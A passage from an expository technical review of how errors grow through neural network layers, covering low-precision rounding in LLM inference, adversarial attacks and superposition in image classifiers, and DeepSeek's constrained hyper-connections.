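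- fresh error from rounding in the current layer
- error inherited from earlier layers through the residual stream
- error inherited from earlier tokens through the KV cache, where the model stores the results that attention needs from those tokens

In Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error grew exponentially with depth. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the layers amplify the noise. But they measured absolute error, which could grow this way even if no layer had a gain above one. BF16 rounding errors are proportional to the number being rounded, so the new errors get larger as the residual stream grows. If the stream grows by 5% per layer and every layer has a gain of exactly one, the squared error still eventually grows by about 10% per layer.

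Zhu and colleagues found that the first layers contribute little to the final error, which also suggests that fresh errors grow with depth. If fresh errors were equal across layers and the gain were above one, the first layers would contribute most. Their breakdown of the error by layer is approximate, because it adds the squared error of each update to the squared error already present and leaves out the cross-term, which Chen and colleagues found to be large in a quantised Qwen3-32B.

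Their remedy, HEAL, reduces the fresh errors but does not change the weights, so the network still amplifies an error in the same way. HEAL keeps the residual stream in 32 bits and uses FP16 for matrix multiplications. It stores the vectors used by attention as 16-bit integers with a shared scale, which wastes fewer bits than a floating-point format. It also splits each number entering a matrix multiplication into a main part and a small remainder, multiplies both in FP16 and adds the results.

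The table shows the effect on Qwen3-8B. The error is the root-mean-square error per entry of the final hidden state. The last column gives the share of 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions on which the model's answer differed from its answer in the FP32 reference run.

| Arithmetic | Final error | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.040 | 9.70% |
| FP16 | 0.0083 | 4.90% |
| HEAL, first step | 0.0031 | 2.16% |
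| HEAL, first two steps | 0.0018 | 1.25% |
| HEAL, all steps | 0.00025 | 0.06% |
| FP32 | 0.000014 | 0.01% |

Across the five models, BF16 changed 8% to 17% of the answers, while the full method changed at most 0.1%. On an H100 GPU, Qwen3-14B took 42 milliseconds per token in BF16, 92 with HEAL and 547 in FP32.

Zhu and colleagues describe a "divergence threshold", an error level below which answers rarely change and above which they change often. A threshold makes sense for a single token, because the model picks the token with the highest score and an error matters only if it is large enough to close the gap to the second-highest. This gap varies from token to token, so the threshold becomes less sharp over many tokens. A gradual, roughly proportional relation fits the figures better than a sharp threshold. Between FP16 and the first two steps of HEAL, the final error in the table falls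 by a factor of 4.5 and the share of changed answers by a factor of 3.9. Across the five models, the last step reduces the error by a factor of 7 to 13 and the share of changed answers by a factor of 7 to 21.

### A bound that does not grow with depth

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied much larger rounding errors in *ECHO*. When a model is too large or too slow for one GPU, engineers split its weight matrices across several. Each GPU computes part of every update, then the GPUs exchange their parts and add them up. They do this twice per layer, after attention and after the feed-forward part, so a model with 28 layers has 56 exchanges. ECHO saves time by sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which adds a rounding error at every exchange.

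If each rounding error is at most q in size and all of them point the same way, the errors from N exchanges can add up to Nq, even before any layer amplifies them. ECHO limits this sum by having the GPUs calculate each error they make and subtract a weighted average of recent errors at the following exchanges. With full correction, the sum never exceeds about 2.1q at any depth, even for the worst possible sequence of errors.

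The errors still pass through the later layers, and for this part Xie and colleagues need an assumption about the network. Let σ(k) be the root-mean-square entry of the hidden state before exchange k, and let v be an error that reaches this point from an earlier exchange. They assume that, on average over random errors,

|v + Jv|² ≤ (1 + ε(k))·(σ(k+1)²/σ(k)²)·|v|²

where J is the Jacobian of the branch, and all the ε(k) together add up to at most a constant Λ that does not depend on depth. In the terms used here, the typical relative gain may exceed one at some layers, but the excess must not keep accumulating. The squared relative error then grows by a factor of at most e^Λ. From this they prove that the final relative error stays within a constant multiple of a single rounding error at any depth. The proof covers only the linear part of the error.

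A bound that is independent of depth can still be large. With Λ = 1 the relative error may grow by a factor of 1.65, and with Λ = 10 by a factor of 148. The assumption also limits the error more than the correction does. Even without correction, the squared relative error under the same assumption grows only as the logarithm of the number of exchanges, because an error matters less once the residual stream has grown.

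The version of ECHO used in the experiments corrects only three quarters of each error, since full correction tends to overshoot. The remaining quarter can accumulate, so the worst-case sum grows with depth again. For 56 exchanges, this sum is about 15.6q, compared with 56q without correction.

Xie and colleagues also show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. They construct a network in which every block multiplies errors in one fixed direction by 1 + c/σ(k) and leaves other errors unchanged. Suppose c is 1 and σ(k)² starts at 1 and rises by 1 per block. After 100 blocks, an error in that direction has grown about 15 million times, while the hidden state has grown tenfold. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, only about 1/64 of a random error's size lies in that direction, but the error still grows about 24,000-fold relative to the hidden state. No correction of this kind can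 give such a network a bound that is independent of depth.

### Do trained transformers meet the assumption?

Xie and colleagues cite two other papers as evidence that trained transformers behave well, but did not measure the gains of their own models. In one of those papers, Budzinskiy and colleagues measured error growth in GPT-2 XL. The errors may well have grown no faster than the residual stream, but this is only one model, from 2019.

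The other is *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026). They found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so the two papers do not support each other in the same model.

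An update is also not a rounding error, so a layer could oppose the previous update and still amplify random errors. In a more direct test, Patrawala and colleagues computed the Jacobian J of a layer's update in Llama 3.1 8B and averaged it with its transpose. A negative eigenvalue of the resulting matrix means that the layer opposes an error in that direction. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so the cross-term 2 v·Jv is negative in most of these directions, which lowers the gain. Whether the gain falls below one also depends on the size of the eigenvalues and on the term |Jv|², which always adds to the error. Among the directions that the previous layer used heavily, some had eigenvalues near −1, which removes an error's component in that direction, and others had eigenvalues near 0.5, which enlarges it by half.

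The most direct evidence against an explosion of error comes from Basu and colleagues' measurements of the ratio ρ, which limit the growth of relative error in Qwen3-8B to about elevenfold. ECHO's results also count against an explosion. Rounding to 4 bits at all 72 exchanges of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity from 9.70 to only 10.45 without the correction, and to 9.80 with it.

### Do the findings conflict?

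*TTrace* (2025), a paper on finding bugs in distributed training, reports that the relative rounding errors in Llama and other models stay within a small multiple of the machine precision. This need not contradict the gains in the millions or the exponential growth, because the four papers measured different things.

| Paper | Source of error | Measure | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | One disturbance of the input, often far below the rounding floor | Absolute | Very rapid up to the floor |
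| Zhu and colleagues | BF16 rounding in every layer | Absolute, squared | Exponential |
| Xie and colleagues | 4-bit rounding, twice per layer | Relative | Bounded if the assumption holds |
| *TTrace* | Ordinary rounding during training | Relative | A small multiple of machine precision |

Islam and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in FP32, so their results can be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues report a mean squared error of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per entry of the final hidden state, which gives an error vector of length 0.0011 over 4,096 entries. The largest changes Islam and colleagues observed, 0.0001 and 0.015, lie on either side of this value. The gains in the millions therefore lead to final errors similar in size to those from ordinary rounding in an undisturbed model.

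The exponential growth in Qwen3-14B is harder to reconcile with ECHO's assumption, because Zhu and colleagues do not report the size of the hidden state at each layer. If the hidden state grew as fast as the error, the assumption could hold. In other Qwen3 models, the hidden state grows sharply in the last quarter of the layers. Dividing the error by the size of the hidden state at every layer would show whether the assumption holds.

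### From layers to generated text

Errors can also build up from token to token. A model has a fixed number of layers, but it may generate thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

Choosing a token works like very coarse rounding. If the error does not change which token has the highest score, the model outputs the same token, although the error remains in the KV cache. If the choice changes, the texts produced with and without the error differ by a whole word or piece of a word. From then on, the model is processing a different input, and the gain of its layers no longer describes the difference.

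Islam and colleagues show that a tiny change to an input can change which token scores highest. They adjusted an input until the two best tokens had almost equal scores, then varied it by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions. On a grid with steps of 10⁻¹⁰, about 16% of neighbouring points had different top-scoring tokens, in hundreds of separate patches. Such near-ties are rare, and without this adjustment the best token usually led by a clear margin that hardly changed. But a longer text is more likely to contain a change. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, an answer of 750 tokens has a 53% chance of containing at least one change. At one token in 10,000, the chance is 7%.

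This is why Zhu and colleagues made both models process the same tokens when they measured hidden-state errors, but let them generate text freely when they counted changed answers. The percentages of changed answers therefore reflect both rounding within the layers and all the later differences caused by the first changed token. Because they measure only final answers, they miss texts that differ but reach the same answer.

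Xie and colleagues attribute one of ECHO's weaker results to the length of the model's answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require several hundred tokens of working, 4-bit communication lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 49.8% to 46.2%. On GPQA, where the model only has to choose an option, accuracy fell by less than one point. But it also fell by 2.5 points on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation. Using 8 bits in the first half of the layers brought the GSM8K score back to 49.8%. Xie and colleagues argue that early errors do more damage because they pass through more layers, but they do not report a test that uses 8 bits in the second half instead.

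Rounding errors can change many of a model's answers without making it much less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues ran a version of Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 9.4% of its answers to medical questions differed from those it gave in FP32, but its accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 75.8%. Both runs used the same rounded weights, so the differences came from the arithmetic. Many of the answers that changed even at fairly high precision were to questions on which the model was uncertain between several options.

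## Adversarial inputs and overlapping features

An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An altered image often looks unchanged to a person. Trained networks tolerate quite a lot of random noise, which does far less harm than an attack of the same size because the attacker chooses the direction of the error. Unless stated otherwise, gains in this section are for the error actually present.

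### Choosing the direction

A layer that doubles the first coordinate of an error and halves the second turns an error of (1, 0) into one of size 2 and an error of (0, 1) into one of size 0.5. The typical gain for an error in a random direction is √((4 + 0.25)/2), or about 1.46. An attacker who knows the layer puts the whole error in the first coordinate and gets a gain of 2.

The advantage is much larger with more coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose every layer doubles errors in one direction and halves them in the other 3,071. An error of size 1 then changes as follows.

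| Layers | Error aimed at the doubled direction | Error in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 18.5 |

The random error shrinks at first because almost all of it lies in directions that the layers halve. But about 1/55 of its length lies in the doubled direction (√3,072 is about 55), and this part eventually makes up most of the error. From then on, both errors double at every layer, and the aimed error stays 55 times as large as the random one. A test that used random noise and covered only the first three layers would make this network appear to shrink errors.

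The layers of a real network amplify different directions, so the attacker needs the direction that the network as a whole amplifies most. This is still a simplification, because the attacker wants to raise a wrong class's score above the right one's, and the largest error in the hidden state does not always do this best.

Attackers use the gradient, which shows how each input number affects the scores, to choose a direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every number by the maximum allowed amount in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Suppose changing any one of the 3,072 numbers by 1 would change a score by 0.01, up or down, and the attacker may change each by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. FGSM then changes the score by 0.96, while changes of the same size with random signs typically change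 it by 0.017. The attacker's changes all move the score the same way, like coherent errors, while the random ones partly cancel, like independent errors. Enforcing a Lipschitz bound on the network limits this advantage because it limits the gain in every direction.

### Early studies of hidden layers

The phrase "error amplification effect" comes from 2018 work on image denoisers by Liao and colleagues. A denoiser can remove most of an attack from an image, but the classifier's layers progressively amplify what is left until the answer is wrong again. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their denoiser so that the classifier would respond to the denoised image as it does to the clean one, instead of training it to match the clean image's pixels.

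In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed clean images and their attacked versions through the same classifier and averaged the absolute difference in each neuron's output over many images. The neurons with the largest differences contributed most to the wrong answers. Training that kept these neurons stable made the classifiers more robust, and ordinary *adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked images, also reduced the differences. The differences are not scaled by the size of the hidden state, so they may grow from one layer to the next only because the hidden state does.

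### Growth at a few transitions

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, followed attacks from layer to layer. They used four image classifiers, two with residual connections (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and two without (VGG-11 and VGG-13), on each of three datasets, which gives 12 combinations. They divided each network into seven or eight transitions between stages and computed

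A(k) = (|e(k+1)|²/D(k+1)) / (|e(k)|²/D(k))

where D(k) is the number of entries in hidden state k. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The square root of A is the factor by which the root-mean-square entry of the error grows. It equals the gain in length only if both stages have the same number of entries.

For comparison, they measured the same ratio for harmless changes to the image (random cropping, horizontal flipping and random noise). They set a bound for each transition at the mean of these ratios plus three standard deviations. 3.6% of harmless changes exceeded the bound at one or more transitions, compared with 87.5% of attacks. On average, an attack's largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of its ratios.

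| Dataset | Networks | Attacks exceeding a bound | Share of the largest ratio | Usual place of the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 98%, 90% | 90%, 76% | Last hidden state to class scores |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 96%, 97% | 67%, 63% | Last hidden state to class scores |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83%, 84% | 60%, 51% | Third to fourth group of layers |
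| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82%, 84% | 80%, 78% | Fourth to fifth group of layers |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 85%, 86% | 76%, 71% | Third to fourth group of layers |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84%, 82% | 53%, 78% | Input to first group of layers |

If eight transitions amplified an error equally, each would have a share of 12.5%. If one has a share of 70% and the other seven are equal, its ratio is about 16 times as large as each of theirs. The square root of 16 is four, so the error grows about four times as much at that transition as at each of the others. The transition where the error grows most depends on the dataset and the network, so there is no general rule that attacks grow mainly in the late layers.

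Dividing by the number of entries exaggerates some of these shares. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the last step goes from 512 numbers to ten class scores, so A is about 51 even if the error keeps the same length. This does not affect the comparison with harmless changes, because the same factor enters both sides, but it does affect the share of the largest ratio. Yun and colleagues give this share only for attacks, so it is unclear whether the concentration is specific to them.

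The harmless changes are also larger than the attacks. Flipping or cropping an image changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, and a large error can grow less before it is as large as the hidden state. The gap between 3.6% and 87.5% may therefore reflect the size of the errors as well as their direction.

Some attacked images stayed within every bound and so did not stand out. These were about 24% of the images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change just enough to alter the answer, and 20% of those from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but fewer than 0.1% of those from PGD.

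A constant gain describes this kind of growth poorly. Suppose an error grows fourfold at one of eight transitions and keeps its size at the other seven. A constant gain of 1.19 per transition gives the same total growth, but it implies that the error has doubled halfway through the network, when the actual error is either its original size or four times as large. It also gives the wrong growth for new errors introduced along the way, which grow only if they enter before the jump. The recursion still works with a separate gain for each layer, but gains measured with random noise cannot be used in place of those measured for an attack.

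### Using the jumps to detect attacks

In practice, a detector has no clean copy of the suspicious image, so it cannot compute A. Yun and colleagues instead trained small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct the earlier hidden states from the last one. When an attack changes the hidden state abruptly between two layers, the last state no longer matches some of the earlier ones, and the reconstruction of those states fails. Their score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. They combined it with a second test, which alters the image slightly and compares the change in the answer with the change in the hidden states.

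On CIFAR-10, the combined score ranked an attacked image above a clean one 99.99% of the time for AutoAttack and 96% of the time for Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. But neither attack was designed to evade the detector. When PGD was also optimized for a low detector score, 77% to 79% of attacks both changed the answer and escaped detection, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images.

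This figure rose to 93% with an adversarially trained classifier. Most of this increase probably came from the classifier, because allowing the detector to flag half of all clean images raised the figure only to 96% or 97%. Ordinary changes in image quality can also set off the detector. At the same setting, it flagged 79% of pixelated images and 35% of images with strong random noise. Adjusting the threshold using images of the same kind brought false alarms back to about 5%.

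### More features than dimensions

One explanation for why trained networks have such vulnerable directions is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "contains a wheel", that the network represents as a direction in the hidden state. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, a vector of length 1, then the hidden state is the sum of all the a_i·v_i. The network reads feature j by projecting the hidden state onto v_j:

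reading of j = a_j + the sum over all other features i of a_i·(v_i·v_j)

The second term is *interference*. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of n dimensions can contain only n perpendicular directions. ResNet-18, for example, computes the scores of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, as directions 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. A ReLU that first subtracts 0.4 from every reading sets all four false readings to zero and leaves 0.6 for feature 1. The network can therefore handle five features in two dimensions, as long as only one is active at a time.

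If features 1 and 3 are both active, the scheme fails. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. Features 1 and 3 weaken each other, so each reads only 0.19. After the subtraction, the network reports feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are present.

Features interfere less in spaces with more dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only 0.01. With 100 active features, the overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference typically adds up to 0.1. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the total would be about 1, as strong as a real feature.

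### Removing interference between layers

Small interference need not accumulate with depth if each layer removes it before the next one uses the result. Suppose that every feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and that a layer applies the function

f(x) = ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 1½)

to each reading. It turns every reading below ¼ into exactly 0 and every reading above ¾ into exactly 1. Within these ranges the gain is zero. If interference adds 0.2 to an absent feature at every layer, the false reading never exceeds 0.2, whereas without the correction it would reach 2 after ten layers.

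Giving each feature its own pair of ReLUs would take more neurons than a network in superposition has. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that errors can be corrected with fewer neurons than features. They constructed fully connected networks that imitate circuits of logic gates, and inserted layers that correct errors. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a circuit that has about d^1.5 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, and whose depth is any fixed power of d. For d = 10,000, that is about a million gates per layer. The construction works only if few features are active at once.

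Another construction shows how sharing neurons causes errors. It packs T small circuits, each d neurons wide, into one network of width D. The circuits have more neurons in total than the network, so they have to share neurons, but only z circuits are active for any one input. Active circuits leak small errors into inactive ones, and at the next layer these errors leak back. Without correction, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. The first version of this construction relied on an incorrect calculation of how errors pass between layers, and its errors grew too much with depth.

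In the corrected version, small disturbances must have no effect on inactive circuits. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits then outputs exactly zero, so errors can pass only through the few neurons that active circuits turn on. For 2,000 circuits of width 10 in a network of width 10,000, with five circuits active at a time, the theory gives the following typical errors, up to constant factors.

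| | Formula | Layer 2 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive circuits | √(zd/D) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Active circuits | √((l − 1)·z·T·d²/D²) | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The thresholds stop the error from accumulating in the inactive circuits. In the active circuits, the error still grows as the square root of depth, as independent errors do when the gain is one. This is much slower than uncorrected growth, which would multiply the error by 32 over ten layers.

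### How an attacker can defeat the thresholds

The thresholds work because interference is usually small, since the features active in ordinary inputs have directions that overlap little. But an attacker can choose a combination of features that ordinary inputs never contain.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated the effect of this on one layer of thresholds that computes, for every pair of features, whether both are present. If k of the m features are active at random, the interference grows as √k, and the layer needs a width of order k·log m to get all its outputs right. If an adversary picks the active features after seeing their directions, the interference grows in proportion to k, and the required width is of order k²·log m when m is much larger than k. With 100 active features, the layer must then be about 100 times as wide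 as in the random case, ignoring constant factors. This adversary can switch features fully on, which a tiny change to an image may not do.

In deep networks, a threshold can also make a successful attack worse. The function f has a gain of 2 between ¼ and ¾. If interference raises an absent feature to 0.4, repeated correction lowers it to 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0. If interference raises it to 0.6, the same correction raises it further to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, where later layers cannot distinguish it from a real feature. A test with small random errors would measure a gain of zero and not detect this effect.

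*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that a network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs compounds across layers. An attacker slightly activates many features that overlap with a target feature. Each has little effect on the target, but together they push it past its threshold. The false features then enter the next layer, where they can interfere with other features in the same way.

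This is plausible but not automatic. The attacker controls only the input, so the false features that emerge from one layer must also have the right overlaps at the next. Amplified directions must likewise line up from layer to layer for their gains to multiply. Gorton and Lewis also write that an attacker can make the total interference "arbitrarily large", but a limit on the size of the disturbance also limits the interference. If 1,000 perpendicular input directions each have an overlap of 0.05 with the target, a disturbance of size 1 spread over them changes the reading of the target by at most √1,000 · 0.05, or about 1.6.

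### Experiments on superposition and attacks

Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them with a ReLU. It does not use superposition when all the features are active in every input, but it packs more of them into the 20 numbers when they are zero more often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models with different shares of active features and attacked each with a disturbance 10% as large as an average input.

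Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, each feature causes only negative interference in the other, which the ReLU removes.

They then trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models packed fewer features into each dimension, and in the pair of models compared in detail, the average interference was half as large. So in the toy model, less superposition goes with more robustness, whether the experimenter changes the superposition or the robustness. Some of the robust models were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

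For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they trained *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that describe each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. With the same number of directions per hidden state, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' hidden states more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the hidden states simpler, since states that vary along only a few directions are easier to reconstruct even if the overlap between features has not changed.

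They also counted the active features in 100,000 clean images and in attacked versions.

| Stage of ResNet18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Increase with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 12% |
| Group 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 28% |
| Group 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 23% |
| Group 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 39% |
| Group 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 179% |

The rise under PGD would be expected if interference accumulated from layer to layer, and Gorton and Lewis interpret it that way. But none of their experiments measures compounding directly. The toy model has only one hidden layer. In ResNet18, the counts measure the number of active features, not the size of the error, and each stage has its own autoencoder. PGD also optimises its attack for the network's output, so a strong effect near the output would be likely under almost any explanation. Under FGSM, the increase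 falls from 28% at the first convolution to 2% in the last group, so false features do not always multiply with depth.

Testing whether false features compound would require adding some at one layer, measuring how many new false features they cause at the next layer through overlap alone, and repeating this through the network.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that attacks exploit overlap, though only at a network's final step. In small linear networks with fewer dimensions than classes, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between the class directions. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They conclude that superposition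 is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

They also trained 12-layer vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they compared each attack's predicted and actual effects on the scores of the uninvolved classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of this drop is geometric. In two dimensions, any push towards the target class lies within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, so evenly spread pushes would already give a correlation of about 0.6.

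### Robust networks with more superposition

If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found in December 2025 that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted *effective features*. Let p_i be feature i's share of the total activation. The number of effective features is

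F = e^H, with H = −(the sum over all features of p_i·ln p_i)

Four equally active features count as 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, they count as 2.6. Dividing the count F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on tasks with two classes, but often reduced it, by up to 60%, on tasks with ten. Capacity also affected the result. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to give some up.

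The results of Gorton and Lewis fit this rule. Their toy model must represent 100 features with 20 numbers, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so capacity is scarce in both cases. But Bereska and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and the two groups measured superposition differently.

The December result is strong evidence against the idea that a network must reduce superposition to become robust. It is weaker evidence against the idea that attackers exploit interference, because F measures how many features a network uses, not how much their directions overlap in harmful ways. A network could add features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps. The counts also depend on the autoencoder's training settings, so only counts made under the same settings can be meaningfully compared.

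Adversarial training also affects layers of the same network differently. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers and raised it as much as fourfold in the deep layers. If superposition alone determined how strongly a layer amplifies attacks, the deep layers of the robust network should have become more vulnerable. Measuring each layer's gain under attack before and after adversarial training would show whether they did.

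## A large training run with learned residual mixing

An ordinary residual connection passes the hidden state on unchanged, so an error can grow only through the branches. With *hyper-connections*, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, an error can also grow on the residual path, because they replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and let the network learn how to mix them at every layer. In December 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had become unstable during training with such mixing, and proposed a remedy. Unless stated otherwise, the gains in this section are absolute and cover only the residual path.

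### From one stream to several

With n streams, the hidden state of a token is a table X with n rows. Each row is one stream and is as long as an ordinary hidden state. The usual choice is n = 4. A layer computes

X(l+1) = H(l)·X(l) + w(l)·F(r(l)·X(l))

The *read weights* r(l) combine the four streams into one input for the branch F, and the *write weights* w(l) set how much of the branch's output goes to each stream. H(l) is the *mixing matrix*, a 4 × 4 table of numbers that makes each new stream a weighted sum of the old ones. The network calculates all these weights separately for each token. Using four streams instead of one adds little arithmetic, because the branch still works on a single vector, but moving the streams in and out of memory takes time.

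If H(l) is the identity matrix, every stream keeps its old content, as in an ordinary residual network. With learned matrices, an error E in the streams becomes H(1)·E after one layer and

H(L)···H(2)·H(1)·E

after L layers, plus whatever the branches add. No term carries E forward unchanged. Scaling down the branches, which limits error growth in ordinary residual networks, has no effect on this product.

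### The 27-billion-parameter run

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper unrelated to ECHO, compared three versions of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The versions used ordinary residual connections, unconstrained hyper-connections with four streams, and hyper-connections with constrained mixing matrices. Around training step 12,000, the unconstrained model's loss suddenly rose relative to the constrained model's, and the unconstrained model's gradients became unstable.

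To look for the cause, they multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and calculated the gain of the product. They measured the forward gain as the largest absolute row sum. Each row sum is the error that arrives in one stream when all four streams carry an error of 1. For gradients, which travel backwards, they used the largest absolute column sum. They averaged both gains over the tokens of one sequence. Both would be 1 in an ordinary residual network, but in the unconstrained model they peaked near 3,000. An average gain of 1.14 per step over 60 mixing steps is enough to reach that peak.

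The figure of 3,000 is calculated from the mixing matrices and leaves out the branches. Nobody injected a disturbance and measured its growth through the network. The figure also does not show how large an error becomes relative to the hidden state, which passes through the same matrices and may grow just as much.

Still, the figure is much more informative than the huge Lipschitz bounds for whole transformers. It comes from the product of the actual matrices, so it reflects how well their most stretched directions line up. With only four streams, the worst-case and typical gains also cannot be far apart. Four numbers that add up to 3,000 form a vector of length at least 1,500, so the typical gain of the whole matrix is at least 750. An error in a random direction would therefore also grow greatly along this path.

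### Mixing that cannot amplify

The remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only *doubly stochastic* mixing matrices. Their entries are never negative, and every row and column sums to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones.

mHC produces such matrices with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. The network computes 16 unrestricted numbers from the normalised streams and replaces each number x with e^x, which is always positive. It then divides every column by its sum. The columns now sum to one but the rows usually do not, so it divides every row by its sum, which slightly upsets the columns again. mHC repeats this 20 times.

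One round of normalizing the columns and then the rows turns the matrix [4, 1; 1, 1] into [0.615, 0.385; 0.286, 0.714], whose rows sum to one and whose columns sum to 0.90 and 1.10. After a second round, the columns sum to 0.99 and 1.01. With further rounds, the matrix approaches [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3].

A doubly stochastic matrix cannot enlarge an error because it is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Reordering does not change the size of an error, and an average of vectors of equal length cannot be longer than they are. The matrix's operator norm is therefore at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because an error that is the same in every stream passes through unchanged.

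The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the product of all the mixing matrices is doubly stochastic at any depth. If the rows of a matrix sum to one, multiplying it by a column of ones gives a column of ones. Applying two such matrices in succession also gives a column of ones, so the rows of their product sum to one. The same argument works for the columns. The product's entries are non-negative because they are sums of products of non-negative numbers.

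The next table compares a doubly stochastic matrix with an unconstrained one that differs from it only on the diagonal.

| | Unconstrained | Doubly stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing matrix | [1, 0.1; 0.1, 1] | [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9] |
| Gain for equal errors in both streams | 1.1 | 1 |
| The same after 50 layers | 117 | 1 |
| Gain for opposite errors in the two streams | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The same after 50 layers | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

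If the first stream starts with an error of 1 and the second with none, then after 50 layers each stream has an error of about 59 with the unconstrained matrix and 0.5 with the doubly stochastic one.

*The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that the average of the streams in mHC behaves exactly like an ordinary residual stream. Because the columns of the mixing matrix sum to one, mixing leaves the average unchanged, and each branch then adds its update. mHC therefore restores the unchanged path only for the average. The branches can still enlarge errors, as in any residual network.

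### Results with the constraint

The constrained 27-billion-parameter model trained without the loss surge, and its composite gain never exceeded about 1.6. The gain would have been 1 with perfectly doubly stochastic matrices, but 20 rounds of normalisation make them only approximately so. The model's final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections, and its benchmark scores were higher.

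| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
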